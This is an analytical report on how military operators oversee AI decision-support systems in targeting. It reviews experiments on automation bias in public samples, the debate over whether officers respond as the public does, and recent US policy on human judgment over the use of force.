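# What Experiments on the Public Reveal About Military Operators Who Oversee AI

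## How people oversee AI in a command post, and how experiments measure it

Armed forces collect more surveillance data than their staffs can read, and they increasingly use software to sort it and propose what to do next. Such software is called a decision-support system. It identifies, ranks or recommends, and a person, called the operator, accepts or rejects its output. The operator might be a radar crew member, an intelligence analyst or a targeting officer. Operators work in command settings, which are headquarters, operations centres and crew stations where people decide within a chain of command. Their superiors count on them to notice when the software is wrong.

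Serving officers are few and busy, so much of the experimental evidence on how people use machine advice comes from the public. People disagree about how far this evidence applies to military professionals. Some think professionals respond much as the public does. Some think military education makes them better overseers, while others think they reject machine advice too readily. Still others think the job, with its time pressure and chain of command, matters more than the person doing it. This section describes the work, then defines the terms needed to judge between these views.

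### One recommendation, from sensor to commander

In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined case in which analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in their area. The system combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual military movement nearby. Each target on its list has a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the civilian harm a strike would cause. A targeting analyst picks one near the top and requests strike options, which pair available aircraft or launchers with munitions. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks again, this time only for weapons already in position. The munition on hand has a larger blast radius, so the new option comes with a revised estimate of civilian harm.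 The analyst, a military lawyer and the commander who must authorise the strike now weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

The case is imaginary, but US forces already use this type of decision-support system in operations. Palantir's Maven Smart System reportedly incorporates Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model.

An error can enter at any stage, and at each stage somebody has a chance to catch it:

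| Stage | What could go wrong | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | An adversary feeds in false signals, or the data are out of date | Whether separate sources agree, and how old each one is |
| Ranked list | The software favours targets that are easy to confirm over ones that matter, or leaves one out | The original images, including places the list does not mention |
| Strike options | The estimate of civilian harm is too low | The same estimate, worked out again from the map and the munition's data |
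| Approval | An earlier error has already passed through several hands | What evidence the analyst saw apart from the software's output |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe most of these failures. They write that researchers have seen the technical ones in experiments with advanced AI models, and that these failures could plausibly occur in military use.

Checking gets harder at later stages. An analyst can open the satellite image, but a commander may see only a target, a number and the endorsement of a competent subordinate. If the subordinate endorsed the target because the software ranked it highly, the commander is counting the same evidence twice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry more generally that the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The change of plan in their example makes things worse, because the target may leave while the lawyer reviews the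 new estimate.

### Relying too much, too little, and well

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, or hand it too much of one's thinking, even when other evidence contradicts the system. Automation bias is easier to measure when defined as relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

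Relying too heavily on AI leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the software labels a convoy as military and the analyst approves the target even though the image plainly shows buses. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no alert, as when nobody opens an image that shows a launcher in plain view. An experiment that gives participants a recommendation on every trial can detect only errors of commission.

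The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when relying on it would give better results. Kahn gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who takes over, even out of caution, makes a crash more likely.

Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A hypothetical example shows how hard this is. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 recommendations, and count a decision as correct when the operator accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. An operator who accepts everything scores 90. An operator who wants to look vigilant and rejects ten at random will, on average, reject nine right recommendations and one wrong one, and score 82.

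More generally, let *p* be the system's accuracy, *h* the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the operator also rejects. The operator improves on the machine only if

(1 − *p*) × *h* > *p* × *f*.

When an AI is 90% accurate, an operator must be more than nine times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one in order to reject more bad recommendations than good ones. At 99% accuracy, the operator must be more than 99 times as likely, so supervision gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate.

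That sum treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which in targeting they usually are not. If approving a bad strike is *k* times as bad as refusing a good one, the left side of the inequality is multiplied by *k*. With *k* at 9 and the AI's accuracy at 90%, an operator who rejects recommendations at random does as well as one who approves them all, and an operator with any ability to tell good strikes from bad does better. Scoring only accuracy sets *k* to 1, so a refusal that looks like algorithm aversion to a researcher who scores that way may be sensible to an officer who has to answer for civilian deaths.

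Trust, a person's stated attitude towards a system, differs from reliance, which is what the person does with its advice. An analyst with a long queue may say she distrusts the software and still approve everything on the list, while a colleague who thinks highly of it may open every image because the unit's procedures require it. Researchers who judged reliance from a trust questionnaire would be wrong about both analysts. To measure calibration, researchers must observe behaviour and also know which pieces of advice were wrong. This is easy in a laboratory, where they planted the errors, but seldom possible in a war.

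### What a survey experiment can measure

Many studies in this field are survey experiments, in which researchers describe a situation, change one detail at random between respondents, and compare the answers. For example, 1,000 adults might read that the military has located a suspected missile launcher beside a road. A randomly chosen half read that a human analyst identified it, and the other half read that an AI system did. All of them then say whether they would approve a strike. Because the versions are assigned at random, researchers can attribute a clear difference between the halves to whether a human or an AI made the identification.

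Now suppose that the researcher repeats the exercise with officers and with cadets, and gets these (again invented) results:

| Group | Approve, human analyst | Approve, AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Officers | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Cadets | 50% | 30% | −20 points |

A baseline level is how often a group does something, here how often it approves a strike on a human analyst's word. A treatment effect is how much that rate changes when the experimenter changes one condition. The officers' baseline differs from the public's by 20 points, but their treatment effect is the same. The cadets share the public's baseline, but the mention of AI changes their approval rate twice as much as it changes the public's. Whether officers behave like the public therefore depends on the measure, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes using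 different measures.

The treatment effect column shows whether a warning label makes people check more carefully, but estimating how many bad strikes will get through requires the column of levels. Levels are harder to apply from one group to another, because a treatment effect subtracts out whatever is common to both conditions. Even whether two groups show the same effect depends somewhat on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a proportion, since ten points is a fifth of the public's approval and a seventh of the officers'.

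Sample size is a bigger problem than any of these. With 500 members of the public in each half, the margin of error on that ten-point drop is about six points either way. With only 50 officers in each half, the margin is about nineteen, so a ten-point drop among them is compatible with a true drop of nearly thirty points or a rise of almost nine. A study that finds "no significant difference" between a large public sample and a small military one may have had too few officers to detect one.

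Two designs are common in these experiments. A conjoint experiment varies many features of the described case at once (who identified the target, how many civilians live nearby, how much time is left) and estimates how each affects the judgment. In the other design, participants do a task themselves, see advice from a person or a machine, and may then revise their answer. The switching rate, used in a nine-country experiment on the public, is the share of trials in which they do revise it. It is a closer measure of reliance than a question about attitudes. But the overall rate does not show whether people distinguish good advice from bad, since a rate of 40% could mean that they switch equally often when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

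### Four ways a result can fail to carry over

External validity is the question of whether a causal finding holds for other people, treatments, outcomes and settings than those studied, a definition that EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* takes from a standard text on experiments. In symbols, a study estimates the average, over a group of people *P*, of

*Y*(*T* = 1, *c*) − *Y*(*T* = 0, *c*),

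where *Y* is the outcome, *T* the treatment and *c* the setting. A military planner wants the same quantity for a different group *P\**, treatment *T\**, outcome *Y\** and setting *c\**. Each of the four substitutions can change the answer.

A familiar concern about these experiments is that members of the public differ from officers. If differences in age and education explain any difference in how the two groups respond, researchers can give more weight to respondents who resemble officers. This works only for traits that the researchers measured and that vary within the sample. If no one in the sample has targeting experience, for example, reweighting cannot account for its effect.

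The treatment in the invented survey was the phrase "an AI system". An operator in a command post works with a particular piece of software that gives a confidence score, and may have used it for months and may have seen it fail.

The outcome is whether respondents tick a box to approve a strike on a fictional launcher. Researchers hope these answers tell them something about real approvals, and they can make that inference more plausible by measuring several outcomes, some closer to real conduct than others. Survey answers are the weakest evidence of what people would really do when the real act has a downside that the survey leaves out.

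Setting means everything that stayed constant during the experiment but differs where the result will be used. A respondent at home has no superior waiting, no queue of other targets and no legal liability. Statistical adjustment cannot account for these conditions because no one in the data worked under them. A researcher must either argue from knowledge of the work that the conditions do not change the effect, or run the study where they are present.

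Giving officers and civilians the same survey changes *P* and holds the other three constant. This fairly tests whether professionals differ from the public as people, but it cannot test the view that the job matters more than the person. Evidence for that view has to come from other sources, such as accidents and studies of operators at their stations.

Even if researchers doubt that an effect will be the same size in a command post, they may have good reason to expect the same direction, particularly if that direction has held across several groups, tasks and outcome measures. Knowing the direction is enough to conclude that a kind of training helps, but not to judge whether the remaining errors are few enough for a commander to accept.

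### Why the answer matters for policy

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this wording, which had been central to the US position in talks at the United Nations, according to the think tank CNAS (2023). The directive also requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise such judgment, and to review whether that training teaches operators and commanders what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

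The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is more explicit about the danger. Under it, states should train both the people who use military AI, such as the analyst, and those who approve its use, such as the commander, well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023).

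Both texts assume that trained people will catch the machine's mistakes. Kahn thinks that a "human-in-the-loop", a person whose approval the process requires, creates a false sense of security if nothing else changes. But she also thinks militaries are unusually well placed to do better, because they control how their people test, learn and use equipment. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

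The directive covers only weapon systems, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not apply to software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets to a commander. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that cue targets to an operator and rank them by priority. The directive's training rules could therefore apply to one operator and not to another who makes much the same judgment, depending on whether the software is part of a weapon.

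In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft tries to define it by requiring that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near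 misses, which could in time show how operators handle bad output on duty. Surveys of the public cannot observe this.

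## What experiments on the public found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with the help of an adviser. They recorded what people did with the advice and what they thought of AI. They ran the survey in 2022, circulated the paper in 2023 and published it in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Earlier experiments on automation bias had mostly used small American samples, and few had used a military task.

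### Ten aircraft and an adviser

The sample had about 1,000 adults from each of Australia, Japan, China, South Korea, Russia, Sweden, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where it covered only people in cities.

Respondents first learned to sort aircraft by wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with a clear picture, no time limit and immediate feedback, they did ten timed rounds, five easier and then five harder. They had either ten or seven seconds per round, and the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden.

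In each timed round the respondent answered "friendly" or "enemy" and then heard from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the job or as still going through both. The respondent then saw the first answer again and could keep or change it. The researchers randomised who gave the advice, how well tested the adviser sounded and whether the advice was right, which made eight combinations. In a ninth condition the team could not reach the respondent, and the first answer stood.

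### Reliance rises and then falls with knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would be able to tell when to doubt it. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their grasp of it.

They scored each respondent's AI background from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions on AI counted for a fifth of the score. Familiarity, meaning how much the person had heard or read about AI, counted for two fifths. So did experience, which covered programming and the use of applications that the person recognised as AI. They then estimated how often people at each score switched after advice from the AI, holding other traits at their averages:

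| AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All three components rise and then fall, so the shape does not depend on one odd questionnaire item. The right-hand column is weaker evidence. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions fully right, so the 16% for knowledge is based on very few people.

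The 16% in the bottom row has a different problem. Horowitz and Kahn fitted a formula in which the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the odds that a person changes the answer) depend on the combined score *b* as

constant + 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*².

If switching starts at 20% when *b* is 0, the formula gives 16% when *b* is 1. But no respondent scored above 0.9, where the formula gives about 19%, so the best-informed respondents relied on the AI about as much as the least informed. The formula also puts the peak at a score of 0.42, although three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. In the averages without statistical controls, the peak comes at a much lower score, near the mean of 0.22. The data support a hump, but they don't show precisely where it peaks or how far reliance drops beyond it.

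The curve also does not fully test the theory behind it, because it shows how often people switched but not whether they were right to. A wary novice and a well-calibrated expert could both switch in 19% of rounds, the novice out of general suspicion and the expert because only some of the advice deserved it. Horowitz and Kahn came closer to distinguishing the two in an appendix, where they took the switches that either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one and calculated the share that were corrections. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This is better evidence than the curve that knowing about AI helps people use it well, though it covers only part of the sample.

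### Difficulty, testing and self-confidence

People switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But the harder rounds always came last, so some of that increase could be due to fatigue or a growing habit of taking advice.

Calling the adviser well tested raised switching by a little under two points, whether the adviser was human or AI. Describing the AI this way mainly influenced people who already trusted AI more than average. If the same is true of operators, a briefing on a system's test results would have the least effect on those most inclined to ignore the system.

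People switched their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser sounded well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser sounded poorly tested. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public holds humans and machines to different standards, and may trust even an unfinished algorithm more than a poorly trained person.

Respondents who did well in practice changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those with no practice answers right switched more than 25% of the time, and those with a perfect score switched 18% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn read the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since people had seen how they were doing. The score is a poor measure of skill. The average was 2.65 out of 5, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%, and the scores were spread only slightly more widely than the results of five coin tosses would be (a standard deviation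 of 1.21 against 1.12). Much of the confidence that went with less switching was therefore due to luck.

### Why the researchers chose the public

Horowitz and Kahn gave several reasons for surveying the public. They argued that the public is often a good proxy for the preferences of elites, meaning people with office or professional influence over policy, particularly when there is no theoretical reason to expect a difference. AI was also too new for elites to have decades of experience with it. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that the people who identify aircraft in a real national security situation would do it differently from the public. Those people are relatively junior, so a survey of senior officials would have reached the wrong group. Elites in nine countries would also have been hard to recruit, and each country's elite might have brought its own biases. The paper also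 cites research in which experts made decisions little better than the public's.

Paired experiments support the argument from elite preferences, but they measure preferences such as willingness to approve a strike. Recognising an aircraft by its tail is a skill, which people can improve with practice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the test with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who got 77% of the practice rounds right. The point about junior personnel is a fair reason not to survey generals, but junior radar operators are trained too.

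The curve also counts against the claim that operators would behave like everyone else. If reliance depends on how much a person knows about AI, somebody who has worked with one system for months should rely on it differently from somebody who has read about AI in the news. Horowitz and Kahn could reply that operators follow the same curve but are further along it, so the public sample could still be used to predict an operator's reliance from their background. But that prediction would have to come from the right-hand end of the curve, where the sample has the fewest people. They did not treat the matter as settled, and listed studies of people directly involved in military work among the next steps.

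### What a changed answer measures

The 20%, 25% and 16% in the curve are switching rates, and a switch can be a correction or a mistake. Each aircraft in this task is either friendly or hostile, so when the advice contradicts a participant's answer, exactly one of them is right. Switching to match the advice therefore corrects a wrong answer, but it is an error of commission if the original answer was right.

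A later experiment on another task shows that the overall rate at which people switch to an AI's answer can combine very different responses to correct and incorrect advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 online participants whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition, people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They switched in 43.58% of those cases. The breakdown of their decisions implies that they switched about 59% of the time when the AI was right and about 16% when it was wrong.

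In the aircraft task, the overall rate also makes reliance look lower than it was. Let *a* be the accuracy of a person's first answers and *p* the accuracy of the advice. If the two are independent, advice contradicts the person in a share of rounds equal to

*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*.

Horowitz and Kahn made the advice wrong in half the advised rounds, so it contradicted people's first answers half the time, whatever their skill. Across all advisers, people switched in 23% of advised rounds. If they switched only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in about 46% of those rounds. That is close to the figure in the face-matching task, although the AI there was right 92.5% of the time.

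How much harm this does depends on how good the person was to begin with. If a person gives way to a share *s* of contradictions without regard to whether the advice is right, and *p* is ½, final accuracy is

*a* − *s*(*a* − ½).

For someone who is right 53% of the time and gives way 46% of the time, that is a loss of about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. For someone who is right 90% of the time and gives way as often, it is about 18 points. Most of Horowitz and Kahn's respondents had almost no accuracy to lose. An operator who can recognise aircraft would lose a lot by giving way as often, but would also have much better reason not to.

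It is not even clear that the respondents were wrong to switch. Take a person who is right 53% of the time and believes that the adviser, after "extensive testing", is right 90% of the time. When the two disagree, that person should think the adviser is right with a probability of

(0.9 × 0.47) / (0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.53) ≈ 0.89,

and should switch every time. Given what the survey told them, people who believed the description were, if anything, too stubborn. Given the adviser's real accuracy, which nobody told them, they were too trusting. The experiment shows how people respond to a claim of reliability. It cannot show whether they match their reliance to actual reliability, because the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one.

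The advice was right only half the time because, at 95% accuracy, a respondent would have seen one wrong recommendation in every twenty, and the researchers would have needed many more rounds to learn anything about errors. But no armed force would knowingly field a system that is right half the time. Operators typically face long runs of good advice with an occasional failure. Studies of operators can examine how that pattern affects vigilance, which ten rounds with frequent errors cannot show.

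The rates are hard to interpret for two more reasons. Respondents who got no advice could not revise their answers, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their minds unprompted after a seven-second look at a half-hidden aircraft. And in harder rounds that hid one feature completely, respondents could not check the advice against the picture, as Kahn and colleagues point out. Switching in those rounds is weak evidence of whether people bother to check. For this reason, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds to compare errors between cadets and the public.

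### Answering before the advice arrives

Horowitz and Kahn's respondents gave their own answers before they received the adviser's, whereas an analyst whose software provides a ranked list of targets sees that list before forming a judgment.

Kokje and colleagues compared showing advice from the start with showing it after people had answered. When advice appeared alongside the photographs, people accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all decisions. When they answered first and saw the advice only if it contradicted them, they accepted wrong advice in 0.9%. But in a further 1.92% of decisions, their own wrong answer matched the AI's, so no contradiction prompted them to reconsider. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. From their three experiments, the researchers concluded that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but also makes people reject more of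 the correct advice. If that holds for aircraft, Horowitz and Kahn's switching rates probably understate how often people would follow software that gives its advice first.

The order also affects which kind of automation bias an experiment can detect. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a recent article on the ethics of the problem, defines "weak" automation bias as following a machine without looking at readily available evidence against it. "Strong" automation bias is following the machine despite knowing of that evidence. Participants who have just studied the aircraft and given an answer have already looked at the evidence, so an answer-first design mostly fails to detect the weak kind. The weak kind seems the more likely danger for an analyst with a long queue, who may never open the image.

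The effort needed to disagree with an AI also matters. In the aircraft task, respondents had to give a final answer either way, so disagreeing with the adviser took no more effort than agreeing. In the experiment behind *Bias in the Loop* (2026), some participants had to type in a corrected value when they flagged an AI error. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were favourable towards AI also let wrong suggestions through more often than sceptics did. Horowitz and Kahn had found that people who trusted AI more tended to switch more. The newer result suggests that some of that extra switching is harmful, though it comes from a different task.

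### A robot that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured deference to AI in a setting meant to feel much more serious. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike, then took part in a simulated drone campaign. They learned that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

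In each of 12 trials, participants saw a series of eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally". They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its responses did not depend on the photographs, and it disagreed in half the trials whether or not the participant was right.

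Holbrook and colleagues ran this first with 135 students, who faced either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one, and then online with 423 American adults:

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept it when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
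| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Decisions to fire followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, 61.9% of the students' choices and 66.7% of the online group's went against their first identification. The drops in accuracy apply only to those trials. People almost never changed an answer after the robot agreed, so the loss over all 12 trials would be about half as large.

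The robot's appearance made little difference. A physical robot had no more influence than a projected one, and online a talking humanoid changed 67.9% of identifications, compared with 65.1% for a plain machine that displayed its view in a text box. People's opinion of the robot mattered more. Those who rated it as intelligent changed their answers more often, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Confidence in the first answer helped people resist. Students who kept their answers had rated their confidence at 66% on average, compared with 49% for those who changed them.

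Participants would have found it difficult to tell that the robot was faulty from its disagreeing with them half the time, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have been expected to notice. Participants' confidence in their first answers averaged about 55%. Someone who is right 55% of the time should expect even a partner with 90% accuracy to disagree in 46% of trials, which is five or six out of 12. The robot disagreed in six. Participants also didn't learn during the simulation whether any answer was right, so they had no other sign that the robot was faulty. Given what they knew, many had a sensible reason to defer, but deferring still greatly reduced their accuracy. An operator who is using a new system and hasn't learned how its past recommendations turned out would be in much the same position.

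The numbers are also higher than in the aircraft task, by more than ten points if the 46% estimate is right. The difference could come from the robot giving its view aloud and repeating it before the decision to fire, or from the task's reliance on memory, since a person who is unsure cannot look again. The difference is unlikely to come from the adviser being a machine, and the experiment could not show it if it did, because nobody received the same advice from a human. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets, and call for tests with military personnel.

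Participants were less willing to change an identification from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally", a difference that a single switching rate hides. In a real strike, reluctance to switch to "enemy" would protect civilians from some of the machine's errors.

### A reliable adviser that fails once

For an undergraduate thesis on nuclear warning, summarized in *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had under two minutes to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. The AI was set up to build a good record in those four crises and fail in the fifth, when it put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike although the indicators looked fairly calm.

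Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI make one glaring mistake earlier. This suggests that a single failure in training could restore people's scepticism, which would appeal to armed forces because they can stage such failures cheaply. But the groups had only 35, 34 and 44 people, with 11, 3 and 4 launches, so the main result depends on about eight extra launches. Tao also notes that there was no group with a human adviser, so people may have deferred to the AI because it was a machine, or as they would to anyone who had been right four times in a row.

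## The case that elites and officers respond as the public does

Horowitz and Kahn defended their nine-country survey partly by arguing that the public is often a good stand-in for elites. Political scientists have tested that idea for years, mostly with questions about politics and foreign policy, and their results are the best case for applying findings from public experiments to officers.

The argument is that officers have the same limits of memory and attention as civilians and the same reasons to lean on advice when unsure. If a researcher changes one detail of a case, such as how accurate a machine is, both groups' answers should shift in the same direction and by about the same amount. Their answers may differ to begin with, because officers differ from the average citizen in age, sex and education, but researchers can measure those traits and adjust for them. Surveys of officers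 are also so small that chance alone can produce large gaps between the two groups. A planner who wants to know how officers will react to a warning label might therefore learn more from a survey of 2,000 civilians than from one of 60 colonels.

### Kertzer's 162 comparisons

The main evidence comes from *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer. Critics often dismiss psychological findings about politics because they come from students or the public, while elites make the important decisions. Kertzer looked for randomised experiments on both elites and non-elites and found 26 studies, with 162 treatments in total. The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar people. The comparison groups were members of the public or convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit, such as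 students).

For each treatment he worked out the effect among elites, which is the average answer of those who got the treatment minus the average answer of those who did not. He did the same for the public, then subtracted one effect from the other:

*D* = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*P*₁ − *P*₀),

where *E* and *P* are the average answers of elites and the public, and 1 and 0 mark people with and without the treatment. Statisticians call *D* a difference-in-differences. In the invented strike survey, *D* is zero for the officers and −10 points for the cadets.

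*D* was significantly different from zero for 39 of the 162 treatments, or 24%. But 162 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about eight significant results by chance, even if elites and the public never differ. Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks the results by p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were really none), starting with the smallest, and holds the *k*-th result to a threshold of *k*/162 × 5%, which is about 0.006 for the nineteenth. After the correction, 19 differences, or 11.7%, remained significant. In the other 88% of cases, Kertzer could not distinguish the elites' response from the public's.

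Kertzer also compared opinions outside experiments, using 1,504 matching foreign policy questions that pollsters had asked leaders in the field and the American public in twelve rounds between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' raw answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986. Much of the gap therefore came from what Peez, summarising this line of research, calls "mundane" differences such as education, age and income. If leaders' opinions came mainly from special knowledge, the adjustment should not have brought the two groups' answers so much closer.

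Other experiments also found similarities between elites and the public. Kertzer and two colleagues studied how members of the Israeli parliament judge whether a foreign state will stand firm. Signals that required a sacrifice from the sender impressed both the legislators and the public. How credible a legislator found these signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, and military experience did not explain the variation. In five experiments, Bram found local politicians, state legislators and members of the public about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. The result on military experience is more useful here because it suggests that service need not change how people interpret evidence about an adversary.

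### What survived a second look

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reread the studies to check whether all 162 treatments belonged in the count, and removed 23. Twelve came from a study of newspaper opinion pieces and concerned issues that the pieces did not discuss, so the original researchers had expected them to affect nobody. They then pooled similar treatments within the same study, because many elite samples were small and a combined estimate is more precise. They also looked separately at treatments that had clearly changed somebody's answers.

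| Treatments counted | Elites and public differ, after correction |
|---|---|
| All, as in Kertzer's analysis | 19 of 162 (12%) |
| Without the 23 unsuitable ones | 16 of 139 (12%) |
| With similar ones pooled | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Only those that moved the public | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Only those that moved elites | 19 of 30 (63%) |

Kertzer's broad claim held up in the first three rows. Even after pooling, more than three quarters of the comparisons showed no significant difference, and the average size of the gap hardly changed. His claim about attitudes also held up. Guntermann and Lenz compared the answers of elites and the public in the control groups, which received no treatment, and found a correlation of 0.87 without any demographic adjustment. Many of those questions were not about foreign policy.

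The last two rows weaken the case that elites and the public respond alike. Only 28 treatments clearly moved the public and 30 clearly moved elites. (Guntermann and Lenz's text compares these with 139 treatments, but their figures indicate that they counted after pooling, so the right comparison is probably with 90.) When a treatment moved neither group, the two differed 7% of the time, which is about what one would expect, since two groups that both ignored a treatment will look alike. When it moved both, they differed 63% of the time. Guntermann and Lenz concluded that political scientists cannot say with confidence that elites and the public respond alike until they have more treatments that work.

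But 63% is probably too high. In a small sample, an effect is significant only if the estimate is large, and some estimates are large by luck. An elite effect inflated by luck will also tend to differ from the public's, so the treatments selected because they moved elites include some with exaggerated gaps. Selecting the treatments that moved the public reduces this problem because public samples are usually larger, so the 43% figure, which is based on 28 treatments, may be more accurate.

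Some of the real gaps between elites and the public make sense given elites' work. Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020) found that approval from other countries raised support for using force more among US foreign policy elites than among the public. People who have had to assemble a coalition may well care more about whether one exists. If so, an officer might react more strongly than a civilian to information that bears on the officer's job, such as a system's error record.

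### What a missing difference can prove

Kertzer's figure of 11.7% combines military officers with legislators and officials. Guntermann and Lenz sorted the treatments in several ways, but not by profession. Officers, who make up a small part of the elites studied, could therefore respond differently even if the result holds for elites in general.

The samples were also small. In Guntermann and Lenz's recount, 69 comparisons had more than 50 elites. Keeping only those 69 hardly changed the result (26% differed), but splitting 51 elites between two conditions leaves about 25 in each. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average study in political science has a power of 11%, meaning an 11% chance of detecting an effect that really exists.

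In the invented strike survey, suppose again that each half of the public sample has 500 people and each half of the officer sample has 50, and that AI lowers officers' approval by ten points more than it lowers the public's. The margin of error on *D* is about 21 points either way, so researchers would detect the difference only about one time in six. Even if they could survey the entire public, they would need about 390 officers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting it.

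To show that two groups respond alike, researchers must name the largest difference that would not matter, say five points, and then show that the whole margin of error falls within that limit. A few of the studies in Kertzer's set come close to meeting this standard for their own treatments, because they were very precise and found differences near zero. They are better evidence for the similarity view than the much larger number of studies that merely failed to find a gap. They also largely determine the weighted average, and when Guntermann and Lenz gave every treatment equal weight, the average gap was larger.

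### Officers who act and students who wait

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave military officers a counterterrorism problem, then repeated the experiment with students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers. The officers also did more satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough) and less maximizing (searching for the best one). Mintz and colleagues concluded that using students to stand in for national security decision-makers may bias results.

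Defenders of the similarity view can fairly reply that students are a poor sample of the public and that their youth alone might explain some of the gap. They can also point out that the gap is in baseline willingness to act, whereas Kertzer's experimental claim is about treatment effects. Kertzer included this study in his analysis, and its results do not contradict his claim.

But oversight also depends on baseline levels, and the high correlations in attitudes don't show that those levels match. A correlation shows whether elites and the public rank questions in the same order. If officers were 25 points keener to act than civilians on every question, the correlation would still be 1. Guntermann and Lenz, who found the 0.87 correlation, themselves cite the officers studied by Mintz and colleagues as an example of elites who decided very differently.

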